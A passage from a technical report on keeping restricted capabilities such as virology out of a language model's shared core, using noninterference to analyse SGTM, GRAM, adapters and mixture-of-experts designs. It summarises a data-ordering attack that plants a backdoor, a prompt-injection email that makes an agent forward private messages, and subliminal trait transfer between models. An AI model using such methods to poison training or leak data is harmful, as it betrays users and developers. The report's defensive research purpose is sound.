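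Packing the remaining examples together causes subtler changes. In tests on a 160-million-parameter model, Abdullah X found that repacking always produced different parameters from a run that kept the original positions. His alternative keeps every position and replaces each removed example with a blank one that has zero weight. The loss then has to be a sum over examples rather than an average. If two of the eight texts in a batch are blank and the code averages over the other six, each of those six counts a third more than it would in a full batch.

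An optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, can move the parameters even when the gradient is zero. AdamW, used for both SGTM and GRAM, does this because it keeps running averages of past gradients and slightly shrinks the weights at each step. If the core takes such a step for every restricted batch, its final values depend on the number of restricted batches, though not on their content. Abdullah X skips the step when a group of examples contains only blanks, but notes that running it would also be legitimate and would define a different target.

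The quantity of restricted data can also affect which general data the core sees. Roland and colleagues repeated their restricted text three or four times as often as it naturally occurred, and cut general text to keep total compute constant. With about 40 million tokens in each of four restricted domains, this displaced roughly 360 million tokens, or about 2%, of the general text. The procedure would fail a strict definition that treated the quantity of restricted data as secret, even though knowing how much virology text a developer used doesn't help anyone do virology.

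Order is more dangerous. Suppose a model trains on two batches, whose gradients at the starting parameters θ are g₁ and g₂. Let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. Ignoring smaller terms, the two possible orders give

batch 1 first: θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁
batch 2 first: θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₁g₂

so the same data in a different order produce different parameters. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, exploited the longer version of this expansion for many batches. By rearranging unaltered training images, they cut an image classifier's test accuracy from 91% to 26%. By choosing which genuine images appeared in which batch, they also planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, which worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model. These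 were deliberate attacks, and an accidental change of order would be unlikely to teach a network virology. Still, if a program shuffles all the data together, changing the restricted data may change the order of the general data, and the core will then depend on the secret.

A workable criterion therefore treats the seed, the order of the general data, and the number and positions of restricted examples as public. Only the content of the restricted examples is secret. That content can be blank, so the criterion also covers removing the examples. This is slightly weaker than keeping everything about R secret, but it protects what the developer cares about and allows an exact comparison between two runs.

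### Why later fine-tuning cannot help

The main benefit of the parameter-level condition is that it covers everything an attacker might later do to the core. Let b be whatever else the attacker has, such as their own virology texts, the general data and other models, and let u be the attacker's random choices. An attack is any procedure h that produces a result Z = h(C, b, u), such as a prompt, a search through the weights, or a year of fine-tuning.

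With a fixed seed the proof is immediate. Training on R and training on R′ give the same core C, so the same attack gives the same result. For the version with equal distributions, let E be any set of results that the attacker would count as success. If b and u carry no further information about the training run, then

Pr[Z ∈ E given R] = Σ Pr[C = c given R] × Pr[h(c, b, u) ∈ E]

where the sum is over possible cores c. R affects only the first factor, and by assumption that factor is the same for R′. The attack is therefore exactly as likely to succeed against this core as against one trained with R′. Choosing blanks for R′ gives the comparison that matters: the attack does no better than it would against a reference model that never saw the restricted data.

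This also limits what the attacker can learn about the restricted data. Each observation of the core has the same probability whatever R is, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the attacker's beliefs about R. Output-level noninterference gives this guarantee only for attacks that work through the model's answers. The guarantee fails for fine-tuning, as in the dormant neuron example.

However, the guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from building the capability out of b. In Shilov and colleagues' fine-tuning test, the filtered models caught up after 85 to 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of the biology in the full training set. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against an attacker with much less data, about half a million tokens, and say that an attacker with substantially more data or compute should expect partial success even against filtered models.

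Much virology is published, so some attackers will have data similar to the developer's, or even the same papers. Under noninterference, these attackers gain nothing from the developer's training on the restricted texts. They still benefit from the core's general knowledge of language, chemistry and medicine, which may make virology much quicker to learn. An attacker with a trusted account on the full model could also fine-tune the core on the full model's answers. The general data may also teach some virology, which noninterference allows because it limits only the effect of the restricted data.

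### Labels around the model

Most current work on information flow in AI does not deal with the network's internals. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes FIDES, a system that controls agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. FIDES is meant to stop attacks such as a malicious email that instructs the agent to forward private messages to a stranger.

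FIDES labels every message and tool result by who may read it and whether its source is trusted. Each response from the model gets the least upper bound of the labels on everything in the model's input. If one document in the input is confidential, the whole response is labeled confidential, even if the model ignored that document. Before the agent uses a tool, a separate program checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow an email only if all its recipients may read the information in it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in a standard set of tests.

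The labelling is this cautious because nobody has a reliable way to trace which inputs affected which parts of a response. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and lists separating the information flows inside it as an open research challenge. The same rule would be useless for confinement if applied to training, because the network trains on both general and restricted data. Every parameter would get the restricted label, and the developer could release nothing.

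FIDES does not achieve noninterference even in the system around the model. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which rules out explicit flows but permits implicit ones through the agent's choice of tools. They judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent to take any publicly visible action after reading something secret.

FIDES also assumes that the model itself is trusted and public. It derives its labels from the messages and tool results that enter a conversation, and it has no label for what the model learned in training. If a user asks a virology question that contains no confidential material, and the model answers from its weights, FIDES will label the answer public.

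## Networks that satisfy the definition by construction

The surest way to keep restricted data R out of the core is to finish training the core before using any of R. The core is then C = T(G, s), where T is the training procedure, G is the general data and s is a seed. Because R is not an input to T, replacing R with R′ cannot change C. The developer then freezes C and trains a separate module on each restricted domain. Parameter-level noninterference therefore holds regardless of what the network learns.

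Difficulties start when several modules have to work together, because some mechanism must choose among them and combine their results. If that mechanism was trained on restricted data, it can leak information from that data.

### One expert per domain

Tiwari and colleagues start from a language model trained on public data and train one "expert" on each private security domain. Each expert is an adapter, a small block of extra layers inserted before each MLP, and nothing else in the model changes. Fine-tuning a whole copy of the model for each domain performed at most 0.1% better than using adapters and required training far more parameters.

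With 50 domains there are 2⁵⁰ possible access policies, too many to train a model for each, but 50 experts, one per domain, can cover them all. Running every permitted expert is slow, and irrelevant experts make the predictions worse, so a gate picks the most relevant permitted experts, three by default.

A mixture-of-experts model uses a gate to send each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In most of these models the gate trains on all the data, which would leak information if access to some experts were restricted. Suppose an engineer may use a payments expert and a graphics expert but not the expert for a secret project called Heron. Because the gate has trained on Heron's code, it ranks the Heron expert first and the payments expert second for text that mentions Heron. When the engineer types "Heron", the system blocks the first choice and runs the payments expert. The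 engineer can now guess that Heron is about payments, even though the Heron expert never ran. This is an implicit flow, because the secret determined which public branch the program took.

Tiwari and colleagues designed three gates to avoid this. In one, the user names the text's domain. The developer has already measured how well every expert predicts held-out text from every domain and stored the results in a table. If the user names a forbidden domain, the system stops with an error. Otherwise it reads that domain's row, skips the forbidden experts, and chooses the best of the remaining ones. Every entry it uses depends on one permitted domain's text and one permitted expert.

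Another gate needs no label. A public model called BERT turns the user's text and each domain's training text into vectors, and the gate gives each permitted domain n the score

φₙ + λSₙ

where φₙ is the similarity between the two vectors, λ is a constant, and Sₙ is the domain's share of the training samples, since experts with more data tend to be better. Sₙ is a share of the samples this user may access, not of all samples. If the denominator included forbidden domains, enlarging one of them would shrink every Sₙ and could change which expert came out on top.

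The third gate is meant for very large numbers of domains. It sorts them into clusters in advance and searches only the cluster nearest to the user's text. Tiwari and colleagues recompute each cluster's centre from the permitted domains alone, to stop forbidden domains from influencing the search. But they form the clusters using the vectors of all the domains, which appears to violate their own definition. For example, if the vectors lie on a line, with permitted domains at 0 and 4 and a forbidden one at 10, splitting them into two clusters by least squared distance gives {0, 4} and {10}. If the forbidden domain's data changes so that it sits at 5, the clusters become {0} and {4, 5}, and a user whose text is at 1 gets only one permitted expert instead of both. A developer could fix this by computing a set of centres from public text and assigning each domain to the nearest one, so that a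 domain's cluster would depend only on its own data.

The system then has to combine the chosen experts. It can run them all and average their predictions, weighting expert j by

wⱼ = Pⱼ(text so far) / Σᵢ Pᵢ(text so far)

where Pⱼ is the probability that expert j gave to the text so far and the sum is over the chosen experts. If two experts gave it probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Alternatively, the system can average the experts' parameters, weighted by the gate's scores, and run the merged expert once. Neither method uses anything from a forbidden domain. With either of the first two gates, then, two datasets that agree on the permitted domains produce the same permitted experts, the same choice among them, the same weights and the same output, which is what the definition requires.

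### How well it works

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on two older language models. They trained GPT-2 on comments from 50 sections of Reddit and OPT on 79 code repositories, treating each section or repository as a domain. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and compared the results with those of a model trained only on public data and an insecure model fine-tuned on everything.

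| Data | Cut in perplexity, all domains permitted | Cut for the insecure model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit text | 38% | 48% |
| Code, by language | 44–62% | about 75% |

When the results are converted back to loss, the secure design achieved about 73% of the insecure model's improvement on text and 42% to 70% on code. Users with fewer permissions gained less, and those with access to one Reddit domain saw an average cut of 11.5%. Averaging parameters instead of predictions reduced the best result on text from 38% to 29%.

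With 10,000 domains and three experts running in parallel on three GPUs, generating text took at most 1.9% longer than with a single model, and each GPU needed up to 13% more memory. The total computation was still about three times as large, because three experts ran instead of one.

When Tiwari and colleagues withheld the test text's domain but allowed many others, the largest gain was only 8% lower on text and 4% lower on Python code. Related experts almost made up for the missing one, without any leak from the forbidden data. This is good for performance but less good for confining a capability.

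### A frozen base with adapters

A simpler design drops the gate and lets the developer switch modules on by hand. Roland and colleagues used it as a rival to GRAM under the name FT-LoRA. They trained a base model on general data, froze it, and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each restricted domain. A low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices. In their 800-million-parameter model, W has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, about 10.2 million. With 128 columns in B and 128 rows in A, the adapter has about 1 million. Deleting it leaves W exactly as it was before the restricted data arrived.

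They mixed general text into each adapter's training to keep the adapter from damaging general performance. Noninterference allows this mixing. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed low-rank adapters for controlling access to data and deleting it. *PermDoRA* (2026) merges only the adapters that a user's role permits.

Even here, a little information flows from the restricted data to the base model. Roland and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size from trial runs, and half of each run's score was its loss on the restricted domains. These two numbers cannot teach a network virology, but because the base model depends on them, the strict equality fails. The developer could easily restore it by tuning on general data alone.

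On real data, FT-LoRA roughly matched separately trained filtered models on general text, permitted domains and deleted domains, using a fifth of their training compute. On children's stories its general performance was weaker, with a compute ratio of 0.84, against 0.96 for filtering and 0.94 for GRAM. This is probably because all the methods except filtering had the same total compute budget, so the base model had to stop training early to leave compute for the adapters. Roland and colleagues also caution that their small restricted datasets favoured low-rank adapters, which may lack the capacity for larger ones. The design also depends on correct labels, since any restricted text mislabelled as general is used to train the base model.

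### Shards and separately owned experts

Other researchers arrived at the same structure while working on different problems. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents SISA, a method for deleting a person's data from a model on request without retraining all of it. SISA splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a checkpoint saved before training on that record.

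Bourtoule and colleagues require that no information pass between the models and that the voting rule not use the training data. They considered training a controller to choose which model to trust on each input, but the gains were modest and the controller might need retraining after a deletion, which is the same problem as the leaky gate. The models share settings such as the learning rate, so the developer has to check which data were used to choose them.

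SISA would confine a capability only if the developer put all the restricted data in its own shards. By default it distributes data at random, so dropping one shard removes some records but no particular skill. It also has no shared core, so each model has to learn everything from a fraction of the data. On ImageNet, a large image-classification task, top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell from 93% by about 16 percentage points as a result. When the models instead started from a base trained on public images and learned a smaller task from ten shards, the loss was under one point. Roland and colleagues saw a similar problem with DEMix, an earlier language model with equal-sized experts and no large shared core. Its compute ratio on general stories was only 0.25. They attribute this to each expert having to learn basic language for itself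 from limited data.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds a shared core into a design for organisations that cannot pool their data. Each owner downloads a 7-billion-parameter public model, copies its MLP layers, and trains the copy on its own data while the original layers stay frozen beside it. Training beside the same frozen model keeps the experts compatible. In a test with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 across 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 for a version without this coordinated training. The frozen model does not leak private data between owners, because no owner's data can change it.

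The router, which chooses experts for each token, usually needs joint training. Shi and colleagues split it into one row of numbers per expert. Each data owner trains only its own row, and the public expert's row stays frozen. The merged model stacks these rows, and an expert can be removed by deleting its layers and its row. The remaining parameters were trained only on the public data and the other owners' data, so noninterference holds.

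An optional last step breaks noninterference. Each owner trains a classifier to recognise public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer then tunes all the router's rows together on the selected documents. All the text in this step is public, but the private data determined which text to use. Deleting an expert afterwards leaves its influence in the other rows, which is another implicit flow. This influence is probably slight. Tuning also has only a small benefit, raising the average from 46.7 to 47.8, and an owner who needs the strict guarantee can skip this step.

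None of this restricts people who have the expert. Shi and colleagues prompted the model with the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and recovered 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% from a model that was not trained on that data. For sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect it.

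### Users who pool their access

Tiwari and colleagues do not discuss users who work together, but their definition partly covers this case. Suppose one user may read the domains in a and another those in b. If two datasets agree on every domain in a ∪ b, they agree on both a and b, so neither user's outputs differ between them, and neither does anything the pair calculates from those outputs. Pooling access therefore gives them at most what a single user with both sets of permissions would have, and leaks nothing from domains outside a ∪ b.

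When the system combines experts by averaging their predictions, the mixing weights wⱼ depend only on the probabilities that the experts assign. Two users who each have access to one expert's token probabilities can use the formula for wⱼ to compute the combined model's predictions exactly, even if the provider refuses to run both experts for one customer. With modules that add their outputs inside the network, as in GRAM, colluding users would need the network's weights to do this, though they could still pass answers back and forth by hand.

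An attacker with a stolen password gets the same access as one helped by an authorized user. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that activates an adapter when the prompt contains a secret key, and acknowledges that the only protection it offers against a stolen key is replacing it. Deleting a module before releasing the weights avoids this risk, but a hosted model that still contains the module depends on its access checks.

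Some modules may be harmless separately but dangerous together, such as one on growing viruses and one on the behaviour of fine aerosols. Noninterference does not restrict a user whose policy includes both. Denning's lattice also cannot permit two labels separately while forbidding their combination, because anyone cleared for both is automatically cleared for whatever a program computes from them. The developer would have to list the dangerous combinations separately and enforce the list across accounts. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 4 modules have 16 possible combinations and 20 have more than a million.

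### Modules that interfere with each other

Permitted modules can also make each other perform worse. Roland and colleagues compared virology performance with only the virology module active and with all four modules active. GRAM did equally well both ways. FT-LoRA did worse with all its adapters active in every category measured, including virology. *Locket* (2025) reports an extreme case in which merging adapters that teach a model to refuse certain requests made it answer every prompt with "Sorry, sorry, ...".

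*Locket*'s remedy is to limit the merged adapter's strength in each layer to that of the strongest single adapter. In an access-control system, that limit should be calculated from the permitted adapters only. If the calculation included a forbidden adapter, that adapter's training data would affect everyone's outputs through the limit.

Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM's modules combine better. The result surprised them because they never trained GRAM with all its modules active. When they swapped the two methods' module types in a separate test, performance depended on how they trained the modules and hardly at all on whether the modules were small MLPs or low-rank adapters. One guess is that GRAM's core adjusts to its modules during training, which a frozen base cannot do. If so, the modules combine well because of an adjustment that noninterference forbids. FlexOlmo is evidence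 that modules can combine well without it, since its experts were trained in isolation and still did better together than any of them did alone. However, its router selects experts for each token instead of adding them all up.

### The price of separation

Strict separation requires training separate parameters for every domain. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that role-specific adapters take a lot of resources to train and maintain as roles multiply. One adapter per domain takes fewer resources than one per role, because roles can share adapters, but Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that one per user would be impractical for a service with millions of users. Whole experts need more parameters and computation than adapters. FlexOlmo grew from 7 billion parameters to 37 billion with eight experts, and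 it uses 20 billion of them on each token.

The other drawback is that the core cannot learn from the general material in restricted data. Virology papers, for example, also contain statistics, chemistry and good scientific English. An unrestricted version of FlexOlmo, trained jointly on the same data with about twice the compute, scored 51.5 on average, against 46.7 for the strictly separated version. When the unrestricted version was given equal compute, and so half the data, it averaged 46.3, so separation did not reduce performance when compute, rather than data, was the limit.

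GRAM has a setting for the probability that a batch of restricted text updates the core as well as its module. In Roland and colleagues' tests on children's stories, raising this probability from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on permitted restricted topics. It also raised the ratio on deleted topics from 0.69 to 0.89. For their experiments on virology and the other real domains, they set the probability to 0.5, which gives up noninterference in exchange for some of this shared learning.

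## How training with masked gradients still lets information through

Training the core first and then freezing it keeps restricted data out of the core, but the core and its modules never train together. Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM train them together and use masks to control which weights each batch changes. A mask can stop restricted text from updating the core directly, but a module that has learned from restricted text can still change what the core learns from general text.

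### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues' method alters backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the loss. A network's calculation forms a graph in which each node is an intermediate result, and each edge leads to another result calculated from it. For a training example z, let D(v) be the derivative of the loss L with respect to node v after routing. Then D(L) = 1, and for every other node

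D(v) = Σ α(v, u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

where the sum is over the nodes u that take v directly as an input. The weights α are the developer's choice and can differ from one example to the next. If they are all 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Suppose that v feeds only into u, that ∂u/∂v is 2 and that D(u) is 3. With α = 1 the derivative is 6, and with α = 0 it is 0, so the example teaches v nothing. With α = −0.75 it is −4.5, and training moves v in the direction that makes the loss worse.

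The weights affect only the backward pass. In code, Cloud and colleagues replace a layer's activation with

mask × activation + (1 − mask) × detach(activation)

where detach returns the same number but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to the original activation, so every example still runs through the whole network.

To remove stories about trees and forests from a small language model, Cloud and colleagues added 64 neurons to each of the first five of its eight MLP layers. They routed words typical of those stories to the new neurons, deleted those neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on 64 general stories to repair the damage.

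This procedure let information from the restricted stories reach the core. The word "tree" had a mask weight of −0.75 in the original neurons, so the restricted stories trained those neurons to predict it badly. That is an explicit flow, although it works against the capability. Words less typical of forest stories had intermediate weights. By the published settings, "bird" in a forest story updated the original neurons at about 27% of the normal rate, and "walked" at about 84%. The last three MLP layers had no masks.

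Cloud and colleagues worried that the negative weights had created a "tug of war" in which the original neurons lowered the probability of "tree" and the new ones raised it. Deleting the new neurons would then raise the loss even if they held no special knowledge. Preliminary measurements suggested otherwise. Compared with a model that had never seen the forest stories, the routed model had a higher loss on the stories' ordinary words but a lower loss on the routed words. The lower loss is a hint that some knowledge of the routed words stayed in the core.

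### SGTM and GRAM

SGTM masks parameter gradients rather than activation gradients. Shilov and colleagues sort the training text into three classes. On text labelled as restricted, the network runs normally and backpropagation computes every gradient, but the code sets the core's gradients to zero before the optimizer uses them. On text confidently labelled as general, the code sets the module's weights to zero for the forward pass, so the core makes the prediction alone. On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual.

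Each layer in GRAM adds the outputs of the core and any active modules. The label on each training batch determines which modules are active. A virology batch activates the virology module and always updates it. It also updates the core with probability p_as, which Roland and colleagues call auxiliary spread. A general batch always updates the core. With probability p_cr, called core robustness, it also activates and updates one randomly chosen module.

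| Method and training text | Module during prediction | Module updated? | Core updated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, labelled restricted | On | Yes | No |
| SGTM, unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |
| SGTM, labelled general | Off | No | Yes |
| GRAM, restricted | Matching module on | Yes | With probability p_as |
| GRAM, general | One random module on with probability p_cr | If on | Yes |

An explicit flow can occur wherever restricted text updates the core. Information can also leak, less obviously, in the rows where general text updates the core while a module is on.

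### A perfect mask that leaks

A two-parameter network, constructed for this report, shows the problem. Its prediction is a + b, where a is the core and b is the module, and both start at 0. The loss is half the squared error, so for a target t the gradient for either parameter is a + b − t. The step size is 0.5.

Training uses one restricted example, which updates only b, and then one general example with target 1, which updates a. Suppose the restricted target is 3. The initial gradient is −3, so b becomes 1.5 while the mask keeps a at 0. The network then predicts 1.5 on the general example, which is 0.5 too high, so a moves to −0.25.

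If the restricted target is 1 instead, b becomes 0.5. The network then predicts 0.5 on the general example, which is 0.5 too low, and a moves to +0.25.

No gradient from the restricted example ever reached a, yet a depends on it. For a restricted target r, the final value is

a = 0.5 − 0.25r

so anyone who knows the training procedure and the general target can read r off the core exactly, as 2 − 4a. Deleting b does not help, because the information is already in a. This is an implicit flow like the branch on a secret in a program: the general example's gradient is public text's own gradient, but its size and sign depend on what the module learned.

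Switching b off for the general example prevents the leak. The network then predicts 0, the gradient is −1, and a becomes 0.5 regardless of the restricted target.

The core in this example has not learned the restricted task. Raising the restricted target lowers a, because a compensates for whatever b contributes. This kind of leak breaks noninterference but does not necessarily transfer any capability, so experiments are needed to determine how much it matters in a real network.

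### How often the module is on

SGTM switches its module off for confidently labelled general text, as in the safe version of the toy example. But in the Wikipedia experiment, only a random 10% of the non-biology text was labelled this way. The other 90%, about 3.2 billion tokens, was treated as unlabelled and trained the core with the biology module on. In the experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, 75% of the English text was unlabelled.

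A developer could stop this flow by treating all text without a restricted label as general. But any biology text that lacked the label would then train the core, with no module to absorb it. This would weaken SGTM's tolerance of missing labels, which is one of its main advantages.

The paper says that the module is off during the forward pass on general text, but the README in safety-research's code repository, *Selective Gradient Masking*, says that the code zeroes the module's gradients after the backward pass. Either way the module learns nothing from the text, but the effect on the core is different. In the toy example, a ends up at −0.25 or +0.25 with b on, and always at 0.5 with b off. The README's sample code also passes the data label to the forward pass, which fits the paper's version. A test that only checks which parameters change would miss this difference, so anyone checking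 an implementation should also check whether the module is off during the forward pass.

GRAM's p_cr is designed to allow the same implicit flow. It was 0.2 in the 800-million-parameter model, so each of the four modules was on for about 5% of general batches. Each module was therefore on for nearly 800 million tokens of general text, compared with about 120 million tokens of virology (40 million, repeated three times) for the virology module. This gave the core many chances to adjust to what each module had learned. The explicit flow was also substantial, because p_as was 0.5 and around 60 million of those virology tokens updated the core directly.

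GRAM uses p_cr because a core trained alone works badly with a module added. On children's stories with p_cr at 0, GRAM's compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module deleted but 0.87 with one active. At moderate values of p_cr, both ratios were about 0.93. At p_cr = 1, where the core never trained alone, the ratio with every module deleted dropped to 0.79. The core had come to rely on the modules' output, which is fairly direct evidence of implicit flow in a real network.

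As p_cr rose from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on deleted topics fell from 0.77 to 0.71, and the ratio after an attacker's fine-tuning fell from 0.90 to 0.83. Some of that fall is probably because the core was getting worse at everything. Still, both ratios should have risen if the core had been learning the modules' topics on a large scale, so these results are not evidence that it did.

Setting both p_as and p_cr to 0 would remove both flows but leave several smaller channels open. Roland and colleagues' published sweeps do not include that combination, because they held p_cr at 0.5 while varying p_as, and p_as at 0.3 while varying p_cr.

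### Weights that both kinds of text update

The masks cover only the parameters the developer assigns to them, and some parts of a transformer are awkward to assign. The largest such part is the embedding table, which stores a vector for every token. In Shilov and colleagues' models, the same table also converts the network's final vector into scores for the next token.

The Wikipedia experiment treated the embeddings as core and masked their gradients on restricted text. The bilingual experiment let both languages update the embeddings, because Spanish uses many tokens that English does not. The embedding table has 50,257 × 512 entries, about 40% of the 64-million-parameter bilingual model. All of it survived ablation, so a user would receive a model that restricted text had directly trained in part. Yet with perfect labels, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as filtering did. The embeddings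 evidently held little usable Spanish by themselves, although they could help someone retrain the model to recover it faster. The sample configuration in safety-research's README also leaves embedding gradients unmasked, so a developer who copies it will get the leakier version.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the running vector between steps, are also shared. According to a footnote in the SGTM paper, their parameters are joint, meaning that all text updates them and ablation leaves them in place. In the standard form of the architecture that SGTM extends, the 254-million-parameter model would have about 68,000 of these parameters, or 0.03% of the total. They probably couldn't hold much virology, but a strict equality test on the core would still fail. GRAM puts the embeddings, attention and normalisation in its core set, so restricted text updates them only when p_as allows it.

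The down-projections are a more serious gap, and the original form of gradient routing leaves them open. An MLP layer calculates

a = φ(W₁x), y = W₂a

where φ is a simple nonlinear function and W₂, the down-projection, maps the neurons' activations back to the running vector. If g is the gradient of the loss at y, then the gradient for W₂ is g aᵀ. A mask on the gradient at a stops learning in W₁, which comes earlier in the calculation. It changes neither g nor a, so W₂ goes on learning from restricted text as before. The same is true of the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. In the 254-million-parameter model, these two kinds of matrix make up about a third of all the weights.

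SGTM closes this gap by zeroing the gradients of W₂, except in the module's part. Shilov and colleagues say that a third technique, activation masking, also leaves down-projections open. It sets the core neurons' activations to zero while restricted text passes through. Judging by the formula, this gap seems much smaller, because g aᵀ is zero wherever a is zero, so only the layer's bias (a constant added to y) is still updated. GRAM avoids the problem by giving each module its own down-projection.

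### What the optimizer adds

AdamW can move a core weight even after a mask has set its gradient to zero, because each step is proportional to a running average of past gradients divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the settings that Shilov and colleagues used, a zero gradient shrinks the first average to 90% of its value and the square root of the second to about 97.5%, so the next step is about 92% as long as the last one. Over a long run of restricted batches, a core weight could move about 12 times as far as it did in the last step before the run. Weight decay also shrinks the weight by up to 0.06% per batch.

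This movement does not depend on the content of the restricted batches, so it is harmless if their number and positions are public. The exception is a weight that restricted text sometimes updates, such as an embedding in the bilingual experiment or any GRAM core weight when p_as is above 0. A large gradient from a virology batch stays in the weight's running average of squared gradients, where its contribution halves about every 14 steps, and makes the weight's next steps on general text smaller.

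GRAM has a separate AdamW optimizer for each set of parameters and runs only the optimizers whose parameters are due an update, so leftover momentum does not move its core when the core is not due one. Roland and colleagues credit this design to SGTM, but the example in the SGTM repository's README zeroes the gradients and then makes a single optimizer call. If that call covers the core, leftover momentum still moves the core when its gradients are zero.

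Gradient clipping can leak information about restricted text into the core even when every mask is correct. Clipping prevents unusually large updates by scaling the whole gradient down whenever its length exceeds a limit, often 1, so the difficulty of restricted text can affect how much the core learns from general text. Suppose one update includes a recipe, which gives the core a gradient of length 0.9, and a restricted virology text, which gives the module a gradient of length 1.2. Their combined length is √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5, so clipping multiplies everything by 2/3 and the core's gradient shrinks to 0.6. If the virology text had been easier and the module's gradient only 0.4 long, the combined length would have been 0.98 and the core's gradient would have stayed at 0.9.

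Roland and colleagues clip gradients to a maximum length of 1 but do not specify whether they measure the length over all the parameters or over each set separately. Cloud and colleagues also clip at 1 in their larger language models, while Shilov and colleagues list no clipping. One number per update carries little information, so a model is unlikely to learn virology from it. A developer who wants exact noninterference can clip the core and each module separately.

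A clipping leak of this kind occurs only when restricted and general text contribute to the same update. This is common because training code for large models processes a batch in several small pieces, adds up the gradients and then takes one step. Adding up the gradients can also cause a second leak. If all the pieces write to the same gradient store, the code cannot later tell which gradients came from restricted text, and the core may get an update that the mask was supposed to block.

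Roland and colleagues solved this by running each part that should not learn on a detached copy of its weights, so that no gradient reaches the originals. They did this to protect the modules, because general text can drown out their small signal. They consider the opposite leak, into the core, "largely benign" because p_as already allows it. In a single run at 200 million parameters, the change raised the compute ratio on permitted domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on deleted domains almost unchanged (0.70 to 0.69). If p_as were 0, however, the leak into the core would be the only way for restricted gradients to get there, and the fix would be essential.

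The number of restricted batches also affects how much the core changes when it trains on general text. SGTM's step size first rises and then declines towards the end of training, so each additional restricted batch delays the general text after it and changes the step size used for that text. This effect disappears if the two runs being compared have the same number of restricted batches in the same places.

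### Switching the modules on later

Between this first stage of training and release, a model normally goes through instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer questions and follow requests, and often through reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning for GRAM models as an open problem, and do not know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation.

Later training reopens the implicit flow if the modules are on and the core is free to change. Another toy example, also constructed for this report, shows how the result could help an attacker. The prediction is now w × m, where m belongs to the module and w is a core weight in a later layer that reads the module's output. Initially, w is 1 and m is 0, and the loss and step size are as before. A restricted example with target 2 updates only m, which becomes 1. The developer then tunes the core with the module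 on, using a general example with target 3, and w becomes 2. If the restricted target had been 0, m would have stayed at 0, so w would have stayed at 1.

After ablation both versions predict 0 on everything, but fine-tuning reveals the difference between them, as it did with the dormant neuron described earlier. With a target of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the prediction to 0.1 × w², which is 0.1 in the version that learned nothing and 0.4 in the other. The core has kept what it learned about using the removed module. Tuning the core with all modules off, freezing it and then tuning the modules would avoid this, but the modules might then work less well with the core.

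Training data can also leak restricted information after the weights are safe. Developers often train models on text generated by another model, and the full model, with every module on, would be the natural choice to generate it. In the safe version of the first toy example, a is 0.5 whatever the restricted target was, while b is 1.5 for a target of 3 and 0.5 for a target of 1. The full model therefore predicts 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the developer deletes b and trains a to imitate these predictions, a moves towards 2 or 1 depending on the restricted target. This leak pulls the core towards the restricted target, whereas the earlier one pushed it away.

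*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) suggests that removing any virology from the generated text may not be enough. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, even though the numbers did not mention owls. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

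Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain this. In simplified form, suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + d, where d is small. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters on some input. The teacher's outputs there differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of imitation with the squared-error loss changes the student's parameters by

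Δ = η Jᵀ J d, so that d · Δ = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

To this approximation, the student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input, even if it is unrelated to what the teacher learned.

The same paper has an example that is closer to a capability than a liking for owls. A small image network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights then learned to imitate, on images of random noise, only the network's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning. The student still classified more than half of real digits correctly.

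The proof does not fully fit confinement because it assumes that the teacher and student have the same set of parameters, whereas an ablated model lacks the module's parameters. The core would have to learn what the module does using different weights, and the inequality does not guarantee any progress towards that. But the full and ablated models share all their core weights, which is worryingly close to the condition under which the effect appeared. The cautious policy is to treat everything the full model writes as restricted data, even if it looks harmless, and to use only the ablated model to generate training text for the core.

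## Why isolating data is not the same as isolating a capability

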